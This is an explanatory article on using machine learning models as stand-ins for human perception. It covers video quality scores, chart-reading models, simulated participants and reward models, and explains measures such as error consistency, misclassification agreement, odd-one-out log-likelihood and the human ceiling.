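# Machine learning models as proxies for human perception

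## What it means for a model to stand in for human perception

A machine learning model serves as a proxy for human perception when someone uses its outputs in place of people's responses. Video engineers have used models this way for years. Designers, psychologists and AI developers increasingly do so too, largely because recent models accept a picture and a question in ordinary words, which lets users ask a model anything they might ask a volunteer.

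A designer choosing colours for the marks on a chart needs to avoid colours so alike that readers will mistake two sets of data for one. The designer could show people three coloured marks at a time and ask which looks least like the other two. Over many triplets, their choices reveal which colours people group together. The designer could instead give the same triplets to a vision model. Athreya and Malladi (2026), in *More Accurate, Less Human*, tested models this way with ten standard chart colours. They numbered the marks, asked each model for the one "least similar in color to the other two", and compared its answers with similarity judgements that an earlier study had collected from twenty online workers.

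A model's reply takes seconds and costs almost nothing, but it helps the designer only to the extent that it matches what the panel would have said. A designer who has skipped the panel cannot check this, so trust in the reply has to rest on evidence that the model matched other people looking at other marks, perhaps in a different task. Researchers disagree about how far such evidence generalizes.

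### What people use proxies for

The most established use of these models is to score picture quality. Netflix's VMAF compares a compressed video with its original, measures features such as lost detail and motion, and combines the measurements into one score using a regression that Netflix fitted to viewers' ratings. According to Bampis, Li and colleagues in *VMAF v1* (2026), Netflix uses this score to choose the resolution at which to encode a title when the number of bits is limited.

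Checks on charts and designs are newer. Reda, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Marks, Channels, and Dead Ends*, want vision models to replace the experiments that measure how accurately people read different kinds of chart. They argue that the results of these experiments shift with the data and with details as small as whether the points are filled or outlined, so no series of studies could cover all the combinations. As a trial, they built a model that reduces each scatterplot to about a thousand image statistics, of a kind vision scientists associate with the early visual cortex, and then picks which of two scatterplots shows the stronger correlation.

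In psychology and the social sciences, the proxy is usually a language model playing a participant. A researcher describes a person's age, sex and education, presents the experimental condition, and asks how such a person would respond. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this from a "digital twin", where the prompt contains one real individual's earlier answers and the model predicts how that individual would respond. *Write, Rank, or Rate* (2025) records similar proposals in research on charts.

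AI developers also use proxies to train assistants. They collect people's choices between pairs of answers to the same request and train a second model, called a reward model, to predict those choices. They then adjust the assistant so that the reward model scores its answers highly. The reward model scores every answer the assistant produces during that stage of training, while people rate only a sample of answers.

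### Same answers, same errors, same process

Someone who calls a model "human-like" may mean only that it gives the same answers as people on most items. When a task has a right answer, they can agree this often simply because both the model and the people are usually right.

The claim that a model makes the same errors as people is stronger than the claim that it is equally accurate. Suppose a person and a model each name 90 of 100 silhouettes correctly. If they miss the same ten, a designer can use the model to find the shapes that people will struggle with. If the model misses a different ten, it flags shapes that people recognise easily and passes the ones they get wrong. Researchers measure this overlap with a statistic called error consistency and compare it with a human ceiling, which is how much people's errors overlap with one another's.

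The colour task has no right answer apart from what people say, so a model that agrees with people is correct by definition. Athreya and Malladi note the same of their own odd-one-out tests. The correct answer for a silhouette of a bear is "bear" whatever observers say, so a model can be correct without agreeing with them.

The strongest claim is that the model reaches its answers by the same process people use. Athreya and Malladi explicitly do not claim this, because quite different ways of organising a picture can yield identical answers. The claim is still tempting when a model matches people as closely as the scatterplot model does. Reda and colleagues trained it on the true correlations, without any human judgements. Its threshold was the difference in correlation two plots needed before it picked the right one three times in four. At all six correlation levels they tried, this threshold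 fell within or right beside the margin of error of the human average. For both the model and people, the threshold was about 0.1 around a correlation of 0.4 and shrank as the correlation grew.

Reda and colleagues take this as evidence that people judge correlation from image statistics. The shape of the curve gives that idea some support, but it is also consistent with people merely gauging the width of the point cloud. They would still find tight clouds easier to tell apart, because the same step in correlation narrows a tight cloud by a larger proportion.

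Different uses lean on different claims. A quality score needs only the first, for the videos and screens on which it will run, and nobody need care whether a regression resembles anything in the visual system. A design check needs the second, because its purpose is to find out where readers go wrong. Kuric, Demcak and Krajcovic (2026), in *What Would GPT Click*, had GPT-4.1 predict where users would first click in twelve real studies of websites, apps and diagrams, with 3,431 human participants between them. The model's favourite element matched the human favourite in 71% of tasks, which sounds serviceable. But the spread of clicks differed significantly in 53% of tasks, and the simulations left out clicks by which people had shown that they misunderstood a label. Those clicks are much of what a company pays a usability test to discover. (All three authors work for a firm that runs a platform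 for user research, so they have a stake in the result, though the missing misreadings are a specific finding that others could check.)

Studies that use simulated participants differ in which claim they rely on. A pollster who wants the average answer to a question needs the first. A psychologist studying a bias or an illusion needs the second, because the errors are the data. Anyone who treats the model's inner workings as a theory of the mind needs the third. Reward models seem to need only the first, but training pushes the assistant towards answers unlike those people rated. This gives the third claim a practical appeal, because two systems that work in the same way should keep agreeing on inputs nobody has tested, while past agreement alone doesn't assure that.

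### Perception, judgement and whose response it is

Perception is what a person sees, and judgement is what the person concludes or prefers. For example, seeing two marks as alike is perception, while finding a chart convincing or choosing to click a blue button to renew a membership is judgement. A model's success at predicting one is weak evidence that it can predict the other. Reda and colleagues limit their argument to speed and accuracy on perceptual tasks and do not address other ways of evaluating charts. They also point out that models of where people look on a chart only weakly match real eye movements once viewers have a task in mind.

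In practice the two often mix. At low bitrates, the older version of VMAF tended to give higher scores to higher-resolution video with compression artefacts such as blockiness than to lower-resolution video that looked soft when enlarged. Viewers can see both defects, but the scores didn't correctly reflect which one annoys them more. Bampis and colleagues think this was partly because one of VMAF's components responded too weakly to blockiness.

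A proxy may also predict people well on average but predict individuals poorly. The scatterplot model reproduced the mean human threshold but not the variation between participants. That variation can be large even in plain recognition. The ten people whose silhouette answers Athreya and Malladi used ranged from 59% to 84% correct. A designer can usually rely on the average, but not when designing for colour-blind readers, who see colour differently from the typical observer.

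Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) show in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* that a model can easily score well on average without capturing how individuals differ. They used a language model to build digital twins from people's answers to over 500 questions, then gave 19 new studies to both the people and their twins. Accuracy, defined as one minus the average gap between person and twin as a fraction of the answer scale, was 0.748. The same language model scored 0.734 with no personal information, and random answers scored 0.629. Across people, the correlation between twin and person averaged only about 0.20. Accuracy can be high despite this weak correlation because people's opinions cluster. A model that answered 4 for everyone on a seven-point scale would seldom be far off, but its answers would contain no information about how people differ.

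*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) reports the same pattern for personality questionnaires, with GPT-4 as a partial exception. The twins in Peng and colleagues' studies also weren't especially good at predicting the average human answer. Their mean answer missed it by about a third of a standard deviation, roughly the error one would expect from averaging ten people's answers.

*How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026), a Pew Research Center report, finds that synthetic survey respondents also tend to exaggerate the differences between demographic groups. To account for differences between individuals, *CLPIPS* (2026) adapts a general-purpose picture-similarity score to a particular person's judgements.

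### Why models that fit the same pictures can disagree

A vision model turns each image into a representation, a list of numbers that is close to the lists for similar images. Even a model without language can therefore take the odd-one-out test. Athreya and Malladi computed a representation for each of the three marks, found the two that were closest together, and counted the remaining mark as the model's choice. LPIPS, the score that *CLPIPS* adapts, also measures how different two images look by the distance between their representations inside a network. *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) uses the term "representational alignment" for the extent to which the internal representations of two systems, such as a network and a person, agree.

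The examples a model learns from only partly determine which inputs end up close together. For example, two learners could receive the same twenty pairs of marks, which people have labelled "alike" or "different". In every "alike" pair, the marks share both hue and lightness, such as two dark blues. In every "different" pair, they differ in both, such as dark blue and pale yellow. One learner comes to rely on hue and the other on lightness, and both get all twenty pairs right. Given a new pair, dark blue and dark red, the first learner labels the marks "different" and the second labels them "alike".

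The twenty pairs could not have settled the matter. A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it prefer one generalisation over others that fit its data equally well. It can come from the model's architecture, the task its developers trained it on, or earlier training data. People have inductive biases too. Most people with ordinary colour vision would agree with the first learner, but on a black-and-white printout they would agree with the second. A proxy for human perception has to generalise as people do, and a perfect score on the original pairs does not show that it will.

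The new pair is also a small example of distribution shift, a difference between the inputs a model was trained or tested on and those it receives in use. The standard VMAF model is designed for a high-definition screen viewed from about three times its height, and Netflix had to add a correction for phones, where the same flaws are harder to see. *Evaluation of Objective Image Quality Metrics for High-Fidelity Image Compression* (2025) warns that quality scores learned from human ratings may also be less accurate on kinds of distortion absent from their training data.

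Several kinds of model recur in the research, and they differ in just those respects that shape inductive bias:

- A convolutional network, such as ResNet-50, passes small filters across the image, so that its early layers respond to local patterns and its later layers combine them.
- A vision transformer, such as ViT, cuts the image into patches and lets every patch exchange information with every other from the first layer on.
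- A self-supervised model learns from pictures without labels, for instance by filling in regions that the training procedure has hidden. The term describes the training, and many self-supervised models are vision transformers.
- A vision-language model learns from images together with text. CLIP, an early one, matches pictures with captions, while the GPT-5, Claude and Gemini models answer questions about a picture in words.
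- A base language model has learned only to predict text.
- A post-trained language model is a base model that its developer has trained further, to make it an assistant or a reasoning model.

The distinction between base and post-trained models matters for proxies. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) bases the finding in its title on experimental records from more than 200,000 participants. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) cites that kind of result to explain why its models of human behaviour start from base models.

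### Four positions

Some expect models to see more as people do as they get better at seeing. Others argue that an accurate model may still generalise differently from people, so it must learn directly from human judgements to generalise as they do. Sceptics argue that matching behaviour, however close, cannot show human-like perception, because a different process may produce the same responses. A fourth group sets aside the question of process and asks only that someone check the proxy against people for the task at hand. Researchers can test the model first and then rely on it, or they can keep a smaller human sample and use it to correct the model's answers, as in the statistical calibration that Hullman and colleagues describe.

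## How similarity between people and models is measured

Each of the four positions depends on some measure of how closely a model's responses match people's. Developers usually report a model's accuracy, but this can't serve as the measure because two learners can score equally well while using different cues, as the ones that relied on hue and on lightness did. A network that recognises animals by the texture of their fur can score as well as a person who goes by their outline, because an ordinary photograph of a cat shows both.

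In *Beyond accuracy*, Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) proposed comparing observers image by image. They took the idea from David Green, who argued that perception research should aim to predict a person's response to each stimulus, not only the average over many. Two observers who use the same strategy should find the same images difficult. If their errors coincide no more often than expected by chance, Geirhos and colleagues conclude that the observers use different strategies.

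Overlapping errors are necessary but not sufficient to show that a person and a model share a strategy. For example, the sorting algorithms Quicksort and Mergesort return the same output for every input but use different steps.

### Error consistency

To measure error consistency, a researcher gives a person and a model the same images and marks each response right or wrong. The observed agreement is the share of images that both get right or both get wrong.

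Because two good observers will agree on most images anyway, the researcher works out the agreement that two independent observers with the same accuracies would reach, called the expected agreement, and corrects for it. The formula is Cohen's κ, which social scientists and doctors have long used to compare human raters:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose a person and a model each get 80 of 100 images right. They are both right on 70 images and both wrong on 10, so the observed agreement is 0.80. If their errors were independent, they would both be right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 of the images and both wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so the expected agreement is 0.68. Then κ = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.12 / 0.32 = 0.375.

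A κ of 1 means that the observers fail on exactly the same images, 0 means that their errors overlap as much as chance would produce, and a negative value means that they overlap less. The 0.375 in the example comes from ten shared errors where chance would have produced four.

It is hard to tell whether a κ of 0.375 is high. To help interpret such values, Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, imagine a model that copies the person's result, right or wrong, on some fraction of the images. On the rest, the model is right or wrong at random, with the same accuracy as the person. They prove that κ then equals the fraction copied. In the example, a model that copied on 37.5% of the images would agree with the person on all of those and on 68% of the others, giving the observed 80% agreement overall.

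### When one observer is more accurate

If the two accuracies differ, κ cannot reach 1. Suppose the person still gets 80 of 100 images right but the model now gets 95, and the person also misses all five images that the model misses, which is the most their errors could overlap. They agree on the 80 images that both get right and the five that both get wrong, so the observed agreement is 0.85. The expected agreement is 0.95 × 0.80 + 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.77, so κ = 0.08 / 0.23, or about 0.35. This is lower than the first model's 0.375, even though half of the first model's errors were on images that the person got right.

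A model that is always right gets a κ of 0 whatever the person answers, because the observed and expected agreement are equal. If the person is always right too, the formula divides zero by zero.

Klein and colleagues extend the copying interpretation to unequal accuracies. In general, κ is the fraction of answers copied multiplied by a factor that depends on the two accuracies. The model with 95 correct answers behaves as if it copied the person on a quarter of the images and got the rest right. Its factor is about 1.39, so κ is 0.25 × 1.39, or about 0.35. The factor is 1 when people are right exactly half the time, so Klein and colleagues recommend using images of that difficulty to compare models of different accuracy.

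This makes κ easier to interpret, but κ is still capped when the person and the model differ in accuracy. If the person gets only 50 of 100 images right, a model that gets 95 right cannot score above 0.10, even if all five of its errors are among the person's fifty. Geirhos and colleagues introduced κ as a score "disentangled from accuracy", and it removes the agreement that high accuracy produces by chance. But a model that is much better than people at a task will get a low κ partly because of the cap. A drop in κ supports the claim that more accurate models see less like people only if the drop is larger than the cap alone would cause.

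Researchers need errors to compare, so they make the task harder than classifying ordinary photographs. On ordinary photographs, people and the networks that Geirhos and colleagues tested were both right about 96% of the time, which would leave about six errors in a set of 160 images. In model-vs-human, a widely used benchmark from 2021, people see each image for a fifth of a second, followed by a pattern of noise that interrupts further processing. They then choose among sixteen categories, such as bear, bicycle and knife. The images include sketches, silhouettes, and photographs with added noise or inverted colours.

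*Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (Wolff, Klein and colleagues, 2026) explains why longer viewing times would make κ less useful, even though they would bring the experiment closer to everyday life. People would make fewer mistakes, and a larger share of those mistakes would come from lapses of attention or slips of the hand. People would also move their eyes around the image, which would bring in reasoning as well as perception. Most published values of κ therefore describe quick glimpses of difficult pictures, which is a rather different situation from studying a chart for a minute.

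### How precise κ is

A few images can shift κ noticeably, and for several years researchers often reported it without a margin of error. Klein and colleagues estimate the margin by bootstrapping. If an experiment has 400 images, they draw 400 at random with replacement, so some images appear more than once and others not at all. They compute κ on this new set, repeat this many times, and take the range containing the middle 95% of the results.

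In simulations with a true κ of 0.5, the range of κ estimates was still about 0.2 wide at 400 trials, roughly as large as the gap between people and models reported in the model-vs-human benchmark. When accuracy is close to 100% and there are few trials, the estimates are also too low on average, because in some random draws one observer makes no errors, which gives a κ of 0.

Klein and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 trials per observer, with accuracy around 75% and never above 90%. Accuracy of 50% would make κ easiest to interpret, but they note that experimenters also have to keep participants motivated, which is presumably why they recommend 75%.

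They then reanalysed two benchmarks. Model-vs-human compares 52 models with people, typically four to six people for each kind of image. The reanalysis supported the benchmark's main finding that people's errors agree more with other people's errors than with models' errors. It did not support many of the reported differences between models, and every model's interval overlapped with those of its neighbours in the ranking.

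The ranking as a whole was more stable than this might suggest. Kendall's τ is the share of pairs of models that keep their order minus the share that switch. It averaged 0.88 between the original ranking and the resampled ones, so about 94% of pairs kept their order. The paper gives the chance of a pair keeping its order as 88%, which overlooks the subtraction. The benchmark can therefore separate a model near the top from one near the bottom, but it can't show which of two neighbouring models is more like people.

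The second benchmark, Brain-Score, ranks models by how closely they resemble the brain, using error consistency as one component of the score. Brain-Score does not store the models' individual responses, so Klein and colleagues simulated them using the copying model. Below the leading model, the intervals were so wide that any of the top ten could have been second.

The gap between people and models could be larger or smaller than κ suggests. People's accuracies in these experiments are closer to one another than to the models' accuracies, so the maximum possible κ is higher for two people than for a person and a model. This difference exaggerates the gap.

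A person who sees the same image twice may give two different answers, whereas most vision networks always give the same one. This inconsistency reduces the overlap in errors even between two people who find exactly the same images hard. *Decision-margin consistency* proposes comparing how difficult each image is for each observer, instead of comparing single hits and misses. With this measure, agreement between people rose dramatically, but agreement between people and models rose only a little, so the gap widened.

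Inconsistent responses also make a low κ weaker evidence that two observers use different strategies. If two people recognised objects in exactly the same way and erred only when their attention lapsed, their errors would overlap no more than expected by chance.

*Pixels over Symbols* (2026) describes another correction for noise. The researchers split the people into two halves and compute the average response to each item in each half. The correlation between the halves indicates how reliable the human averages are. They estimate the reliability of the model's outputs the same way. They then correlate the model's averages with the people's and divide this raw correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. For example, if the two human halves correlate at 0.64 and the model is perfectly reliable, a raw correlation of 0.40 becomes 0.40 / √(0.64 × 1) = 0.50.

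Before the correction, this correlation with people tracked κ closely across the models in the study (r = 0.94) and accuracy much less closely (r = 0.48). This suggests that the ordering of models by κ doesn't depend much on the details of Cohen's formula.

### Which wrong answer they give

Error consistency counts two wrong answers as agreement even when they differ, as when a person calls a bear a cat and a model calls the same bear a book. But a designer needs to know what readers will mistake an icon for, as well as whether they will misread it.

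Xu, Bikakis and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Error Alignment for Decision-Making Systems*, give the example of two students taking a multiple-choice exam. If both miss the same question, it may just have been hard. If they repeatedly choose the same wrong option, they may well share a misunderstanding. Their measure, misclassification agreement, uses only the images that both observers get wrong and applies Cohen's formula to the share on which both give the same wrong answer.

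In the first worked example, the person and the model both got ten images wrong. Suppose they gave the same wrong answer on six of them. Some of these matches would happen by chance, especially if both tend to say "dog" when unsure. To find the share of matches expected by chance, the researcher multiplies the fraction of the person's answers in each category by the fraction of the model's, then adds up the results. If both spread their answers evenly over five categories, the expected share is 5 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.2. The misclassification agreement is then (0.6 − 0.2) / (1 − 0.2) = 0.5.

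Xu and colleagues computed κ and misclassification agreement for every pair of observers on fourteen sets of images from model-vs-human, and found many pairs that scored high on one and low on the other. On badly degraded images, κ was often high while misclassification agreement was low, because both observers failed on most of the same images but gave different wrong answers. Xu and colleagues doubt that a high κ in these cases reflects a similar strategy. Where accuracy was high, some pairs showed the opposite pattern. They failed on mostly different images, but tended to make the same mistake on the few that both missed.

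The choice of measure can change how people compare with models. On images whose textures had been replaced with those of paintings, people agreed with one another about the wrong answer considerably less than most pairs of models did, but error consistency showed no such trend. One explanation is that some images in the benchmark show almost no trace of the object, so people were guessing.

Misclassification agreement needs even more data than κ. In the worked example, it uses only ten of the hundred images, and one more match would move it from 0.5 to about 0.63. Xu and colleagues warn that measures based on errors may be unreliable when observers make very few errors. They also offer a coarser alternative, which compares the distribution of wrong answers in each category. Researchers can apply this to old studies that published only summary tables, but it cannot show whether two observers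 misclassified the same image.

The two measures capture different things, so it makes sense to report both, as *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) does. That paper also grades images by how hard people find them.

### Judgements with no right answer

Error consistency and misclassification agreement both require a correct answer, so neither works for judgements of how alike things look. Researchers often measure these judgements with the odd-one-out task, as in the test of chart colours. Picking one of three items as the odd one out implies that the other two are the most similar pair.

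The best-known collection of odd-one-out choices uses photographs from THINGS, a database of everyday objects. *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations* (Hebart, Contier and colleagues, 2023) reports 4.70 million choices by 12,340 online workers about 1,854 objects. The workers received no instructions about what should make an object the odd one out. Their choices cover less than half a percent of the 1.06 billion possible triplets, but each pair of objects appeared together about eight times on average.

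Asking people which of three objects is the least similar to the others has some advantages over asking them to rate similarity from one to seven. People use rating scales differently, and they may not be able to say how similar two things are even if they can easily pick the least similar of three. The third object also supplies a context for the comparison. People would group a dog with a cat if the third object were a candelabra, but they might group the dog with the third object if it were a wolf.

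Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022), in *Human alignment of neural network representations*, used these choices to test vision models. They derived each model's choice from the similarities between its representations, as Athreya and Malladi later did for coloured marks. A model's odd-one-out accuracy is the share of triplets on which its choice matches the human one, so "accuracy" here refers only to agreement with people.

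Some triplets divide people much more than others. Nearly everyone will pick the candelabra out of cat, dog and candelabra, but knife, table and candelabra could go several ways. To represent this, Muttenthaler and colleagues turn the model's similarities into probabilities. If S(a,b) is the similarity between objects a and b, the probability that a and b are the chosen pair, leaving c as the odd one out, is:

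p(a,b) = exp(S(a,b)) / [exp(S(a,b)) + exp(S(a,c)) + exp(S(b,c))]

The exponential function makes every term positive, and dividing by the sum makes the three probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the similarity between cat and dog is 3 and the other two similarities are 0. The candelabra is then the odd one out with probability 20.1 / 22.1, or about 91%. For the harder triplet, suppose the similarity is 1.0 between knife and candelabra, 0.8 between table and candelabra, and 0.6 between knife and table. The odd one out is then the table with a probability of about 40%, the knife with 33% and the candelabra with 27%.

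These probabilities allow a finer comparison with people than odd-one-out accuracy does. For each human response, the researcher takes the logarithm of the probability the model assigned to that response. The average of these logarithms is the log-likelihood per response. It is 0 for a model that assigned probability 1 to every choice people made, and it becomes more negative as the model assigns less probability to those choices.

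Suppose that, given a knife, a table and a candelabra, 40% of people pick the table as the odd one out, and 33% and 27% pick the other two. One model gives exactly those probabilities, and another gives 95% to the table and 2.5% to each of the others. Both models favour the table, so both have an odd-one-out accuracy of 40% on this triplet. But the first has a log-likelihood of −1.09 per response and the second has −2.23, because it gave only 5% probability to the answers that 60% of people chose. A model that gave each object an equal chance would do better than the second one, at −1.10.

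For a user who wants to know how much people disagree about a judgement, log-likelihood is the measure to look at. A designer, for example, might care whether 40% or 95% of readers will see two marks as belonging together. Muttenthaler and colleagues also use log-likelihood as the target when they adjust a model's representations to fit human choices.

A single recorded choice per triplet does not show how close the decision was. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024) therefore replaces each recorded choice with estimated probabilities for all three pairs, so that the human data also reflect uncertainty.

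### Comparing similarity matrices

Researchers can read out a network's representation of a cat but not a person's, so they compare the relations between objects instead. For example, if a person finds cats more like dogs than like cars, researchers can check whether the network's representation of a cat is also closer to that of a dog than to that of a car. According to *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment*, this idea goes back at least to work by Shepard and Chipman in 1970.

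In representational similarity analysis, researchers build one similarity matrix for people and one for the model, then correlate their entries. Each matrix has a row and a column for every object, and each entry gives the similarity of one pair. The human matrix can come from odd-one-out choices, or from a task in which people arrange pictures on a screen so that similar ones lie close together. Muttenthaler and colleagues used data from twenty people who had arranged 118 photographs this way, which gives 6,903 pairs to compare.

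Similarity between people and models can be measured with a rank correlation, which depends only on the order in which each ranks pairs by similarity. This is convenient because there is no reason to expect people and models to use the same scale, but it can hide a large difference. Suppose that people rate the similarity of three pairs at 0.90, 0.20 and 0.10, and a model's similarities for the same pairs are 0.50, 0.40 and 0.30. The rank correlation is perfect, although people see the first pair as far more alike than the others and the model barely distinguishes the three.

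A single correlation for the whole matrix can also hide which kinds of comparison people and a model agree on more. *A flexible behavioral method for measuring human and artificial intelligence alignment* reports comparisons within categories, such as one animal with another, separately from comparisons between categories. On the THINGS photographs, one network's rank correlation with people was 0.47 within categories and 0.23 between them. The higher figure would mislead someone using the network to sort products into groups, and an average of the two would mislead someone using it to compare similar products.

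Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, examined what underlies such a number. They used the representations of VGG-16, an older image-classification network, to simulate 20 million choices in the odd-one-out task. They then looked for a small set of properties that could account for the network's choices, and did the same for the human choices. Each property is a dimension on which every object has a score, such as how round it is or how closely it relates to food.

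The two similarity matrices were moderately correlated (0.55), but most of the human dimensions concerned what an object is or what it is for, while the network's dimensions had much more to do with how it looks. Dimensions that seemed to correspond did so only roughly. For example, the network had one that resembled the human dimension for animals, but it gave low scores to some pictures of animals and high scores to cages and mesh.

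Mahner and colleagues also estimated which dimension mattered most for each choice. In a sizeable fraction of triplets, people and the network picked the same object based on different dimensions. This is a real example of the Quicksort and Mergesort problem. It also shows why a researcher may want to run a model recovery test, which means simulating data from a known model and checking that the comparison method identifies that model.

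Similar errors may hint at similar representations. Xu and colleagues found that pairs of models with more similar errors also tended to have more similar internal representations. But they had no measurements of people's internal representations, so this result cannot show that a model with human-like errors has human-like representations.

### The human ceiling

People disagree with one another, so no model can agree with all of them. A model's score therefore means little without the human ceiling, which is how well people predict each other.

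The THINGS researchers estimated the highest possible odd-one-out accuracy on their dataset by showing the same 1,000 triplets to many people. A model can do no better than name the most popular choice for each triplet, and it will still be wrong about everyone who chose differently. Estimates of this ceiling range from about 67% to 69%. Guessing gives 33%, so a model that scores 50% is about halfway between guessing and the ceiling. The journal version of *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* compares its results with the ceiling in this way, and describes a model with 61.7% accuracy as close to a ceiling of 66.67%.

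Hebart and colleagues also gave some people the same triplets twice within a session. The ceiling for predicting people's choices from their own earlier ones was 86%. They regard this as an upper limit, because the repeats came only 16 to 20 triplets later and people may have remembered their answers. Still, the gap between 86% and the ordinary ceiling of 68% suggests that a good part of the disagreement between people comes from stable differences rather than noise. A model of one person could in principle do much better than the ordinary ceiling.

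A model can also exceed the ceiling without any information about individuals. On the triplet that divides people 40/33/27, two people drawn at random agree 34% of the time (0.40² + 0.33² + 0.27²). A model that always names the table, the most common answer, agrees with a random person 40% of the time. If the researcher instead scores responses against the most common answer, the model gets 100% and people average 40%.

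The same thing can happen with κ. Suppose three people each get 80 of 100 images right. All three miss the same ten hard images, and each misses another ten through momentary slips, which fall on different images for each person. Any two of them then have a κ of 0.375, as in the first worked example. A model that misses only the ten hard images gets the same images right as a majority vote of the three would. Because it makes no slips of its own, it agrees with each person on 90 images, compared with 74 expected by chance, so its κ with each of them is 0.16 / 0.26, or about 0.62.

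Wolff and colleagues calculated how large this effect could be on model-vs-human. The average κ between people was 0.43. They then searched for the set of right and wrong responses that would agree best with all the people at once. For a given number of correct responses, agreement is highest when those responses are on the images that people most often get right, with some adjustment for how accurate each person is. They tried every possible number and kept the set that agreed best.

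The highest attainable κ was 0.674, for an observer who was right on 67% of the images. As accuracy approaches 100%, the attainable κ falls to 0. A model with a κ of 0.43 would agree with people as well as the average person does, but could still improve a lot.

Claims that a model agrees with people "better than humans do" depend on how human agreement is measured. Athreya and Malladi score a model's silhouette answers against the most common answer of ten observers. A fair human score for that test would compare each observer's answers with the most common answer of the other nine. Using the average agreement between pairs of people instead would overstate the model's performance relative to people's.

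The table summarises what each measure can and cannot show.

| Measure | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | How often an observer is right | Whether two observers fail on the same items |
| Error consistency (κ) | Whether errors fall on the same items more often than chance would produce | Which wrong answers the observers give, or how models of very different accuracy compare |
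| Misclassification agreement | Whether two observers make the same mistake on items that both get wrong | Whether they find the same items hard |
| Odd-one-out accuracy | How often a model's choice matches a person's | Whether the model is uncertain where people are divided |
| Log-likelihood | How well a model's probabilities fit the spread of human choices | Whether the model and people rely on the same properties |
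| Correlation of similarity matrices | Whether the overall pattern of likeness is similar | Which properties produce the pattern, or where the match breaks down |

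## The view that better models will come to see as people do

Those who hold this view argue that seeing well is hard, and that hard tasks have few solutions. Two systems that solve an easy task may have little else in common, because it can be solved in many ways, but systems that solve a hard task are likely to end up alike, even if one is a brain and the other a network. The philosopher Rosa Cao and the neuroscientist Daniel Yamins call this the contravariance principle.

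The two learners that judged marks, one by hue and the other by lightness, are an example. Their twenty pairs were easy enough that both rules passed. If the pairs had included dark blue with dark red, labelled "different", the learner that relied on lightness would have failed and had to change its rule. On this view, a model that sees differently from people has probably not yet been trained on a hard enough task.

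*Naturalistic Computational Cognitive Science* (Carvalho and Lampinen, 2025) applies the principle to theories of human learning. When people learn the right responses to two or three items, a standard model of learning from reward fits their behaviour, but so does a simpler mix of association and working memory. The two make different predictions only when people must learn a handful of items at once.

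### Object recognition and the visual cortex

The best-known evidence comes from monkeys. In *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex*, Yamins, Hong and colleagues (2014) recorded from 168 sites in the inferior temporal cortex (IT), the last stage of the brain's pathway for recognising objects. The monkeys looked at 5,760 images of objects such as faces, chairs and boats, shown at varying sizes, positions and angles against unrelated backgrounds.

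The researchers ran the same images through thousands of small convolutional networks. For each network, they measured how accurately a simple classifier could identify the object's category from the network's output, and how well a weighted sum of the outputs could predict each site's response to new images.

Networks that were better at categorising also predicted IT responses better. The correlation was 0.55 among networks with randomly chosen settings and 0.78 among networks tuned for categorisation without neural data. The best of the tuned networks predicted IT responses as well as networks tuned directly to predict them. A larger network built using a similar approach matched human accuracy and accounted for 48.5% of the explainable variation in IT responses, nearly twice as much as the best older model.

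Yamins and colleagues tested whether IT simply encodes categories, in which case any accurate model would predict it. They constructed a hypothetical observer with every correct label, and it predicted IT less well than the network did. The network's second-to-last layer also gave the best predictions for V4, the area that feeds into IT. According to *STSBench*, a paper that introduces a newer set of neural recordings, later studies also found that the early layers of networks predict the early visual cortex. *Hierarchical optimization predicts plasticity in the macaque inferior temporal cortex* (Sörensen, DiCarlo and Kar, 2026) applies the same approach to changes in IT after monkeys train on objects.

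People who cite the 2014 result often leave out that every candidate network was a stack of filters loosely modelled on the visual system. Yamins and colleagues say that neither this structure nor high performance was enough by itself. The result therefore shows that the better performers were more brain-like within a family of networks that already resembled the brain, which doesn't establish that any accurate system would be brain-like.

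Still, the resemblance is close enough to be useful. Researchers had long disagreed about whether picking the odd one out from a set of objects requires the medial temporal lobe, a region better known for its role in memory. Carvalho and Lampinen recount how Bonnen and colleagues used pretrained vision networks as a proxy for the visual cortex, running the pictures from the conflicting experiments through them. People needed the medial temporal lobe only when the networks' representations weren't enough to identify the odd object, which explained why the experiments disagreed.

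### The convergence hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) proposes that as models grow and learn more tasks, their representations converge on one statistical model of reality, regardless of their architecture or whether they are trained on pictures or text. The paper gives three reasons: fewer representations work for many tasks than for one, larger models are more likely to find the best representation if one exists, and networks tend to settle on simple solutions among those that fit the data.

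Huh and colleagues support this with a derivation for an idealised world made of separate events. Many self-supervised models learn by predicting which things occur together. In the idealised world, such a model ends up with representations in which the similarity of a and b equals, up to a constant, their pointwise mutual information:

PMI(a, b) = log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b)) ]

Suppose beaches and umbrellas each appear in 10% of scenes. If they were unrelated, they would appear together in 1%. If they appear together in 5%, their PMI is log(0.05 / 0.01), or about 1.6. Now suppose every scene has exactly one picture and one description. Beaches and umbrellas then occur together as often in the text as in the pictures, so a language model and a vision model would learn the same similarities.

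Real descriptions leave out most of a scene, and Huh and colleagues accept that models cannot fully converge if they receive different information. In their tests, more detailed captions brought language models closer to vision models. The same limit presumably applies to people, because their eyes don't record what a camera does.

To test the hypothesis on real models, Huh and colleagues found each image's nearest neighbours in two models' representations and counted how many the two lists shared. Among 78 vision models, those that performed well on a range of visual tasks resembled one another more than the weak ones did. They then compared vision models with language models, using Wikipedia pictures and their captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more neighbours it shared with the vision models.

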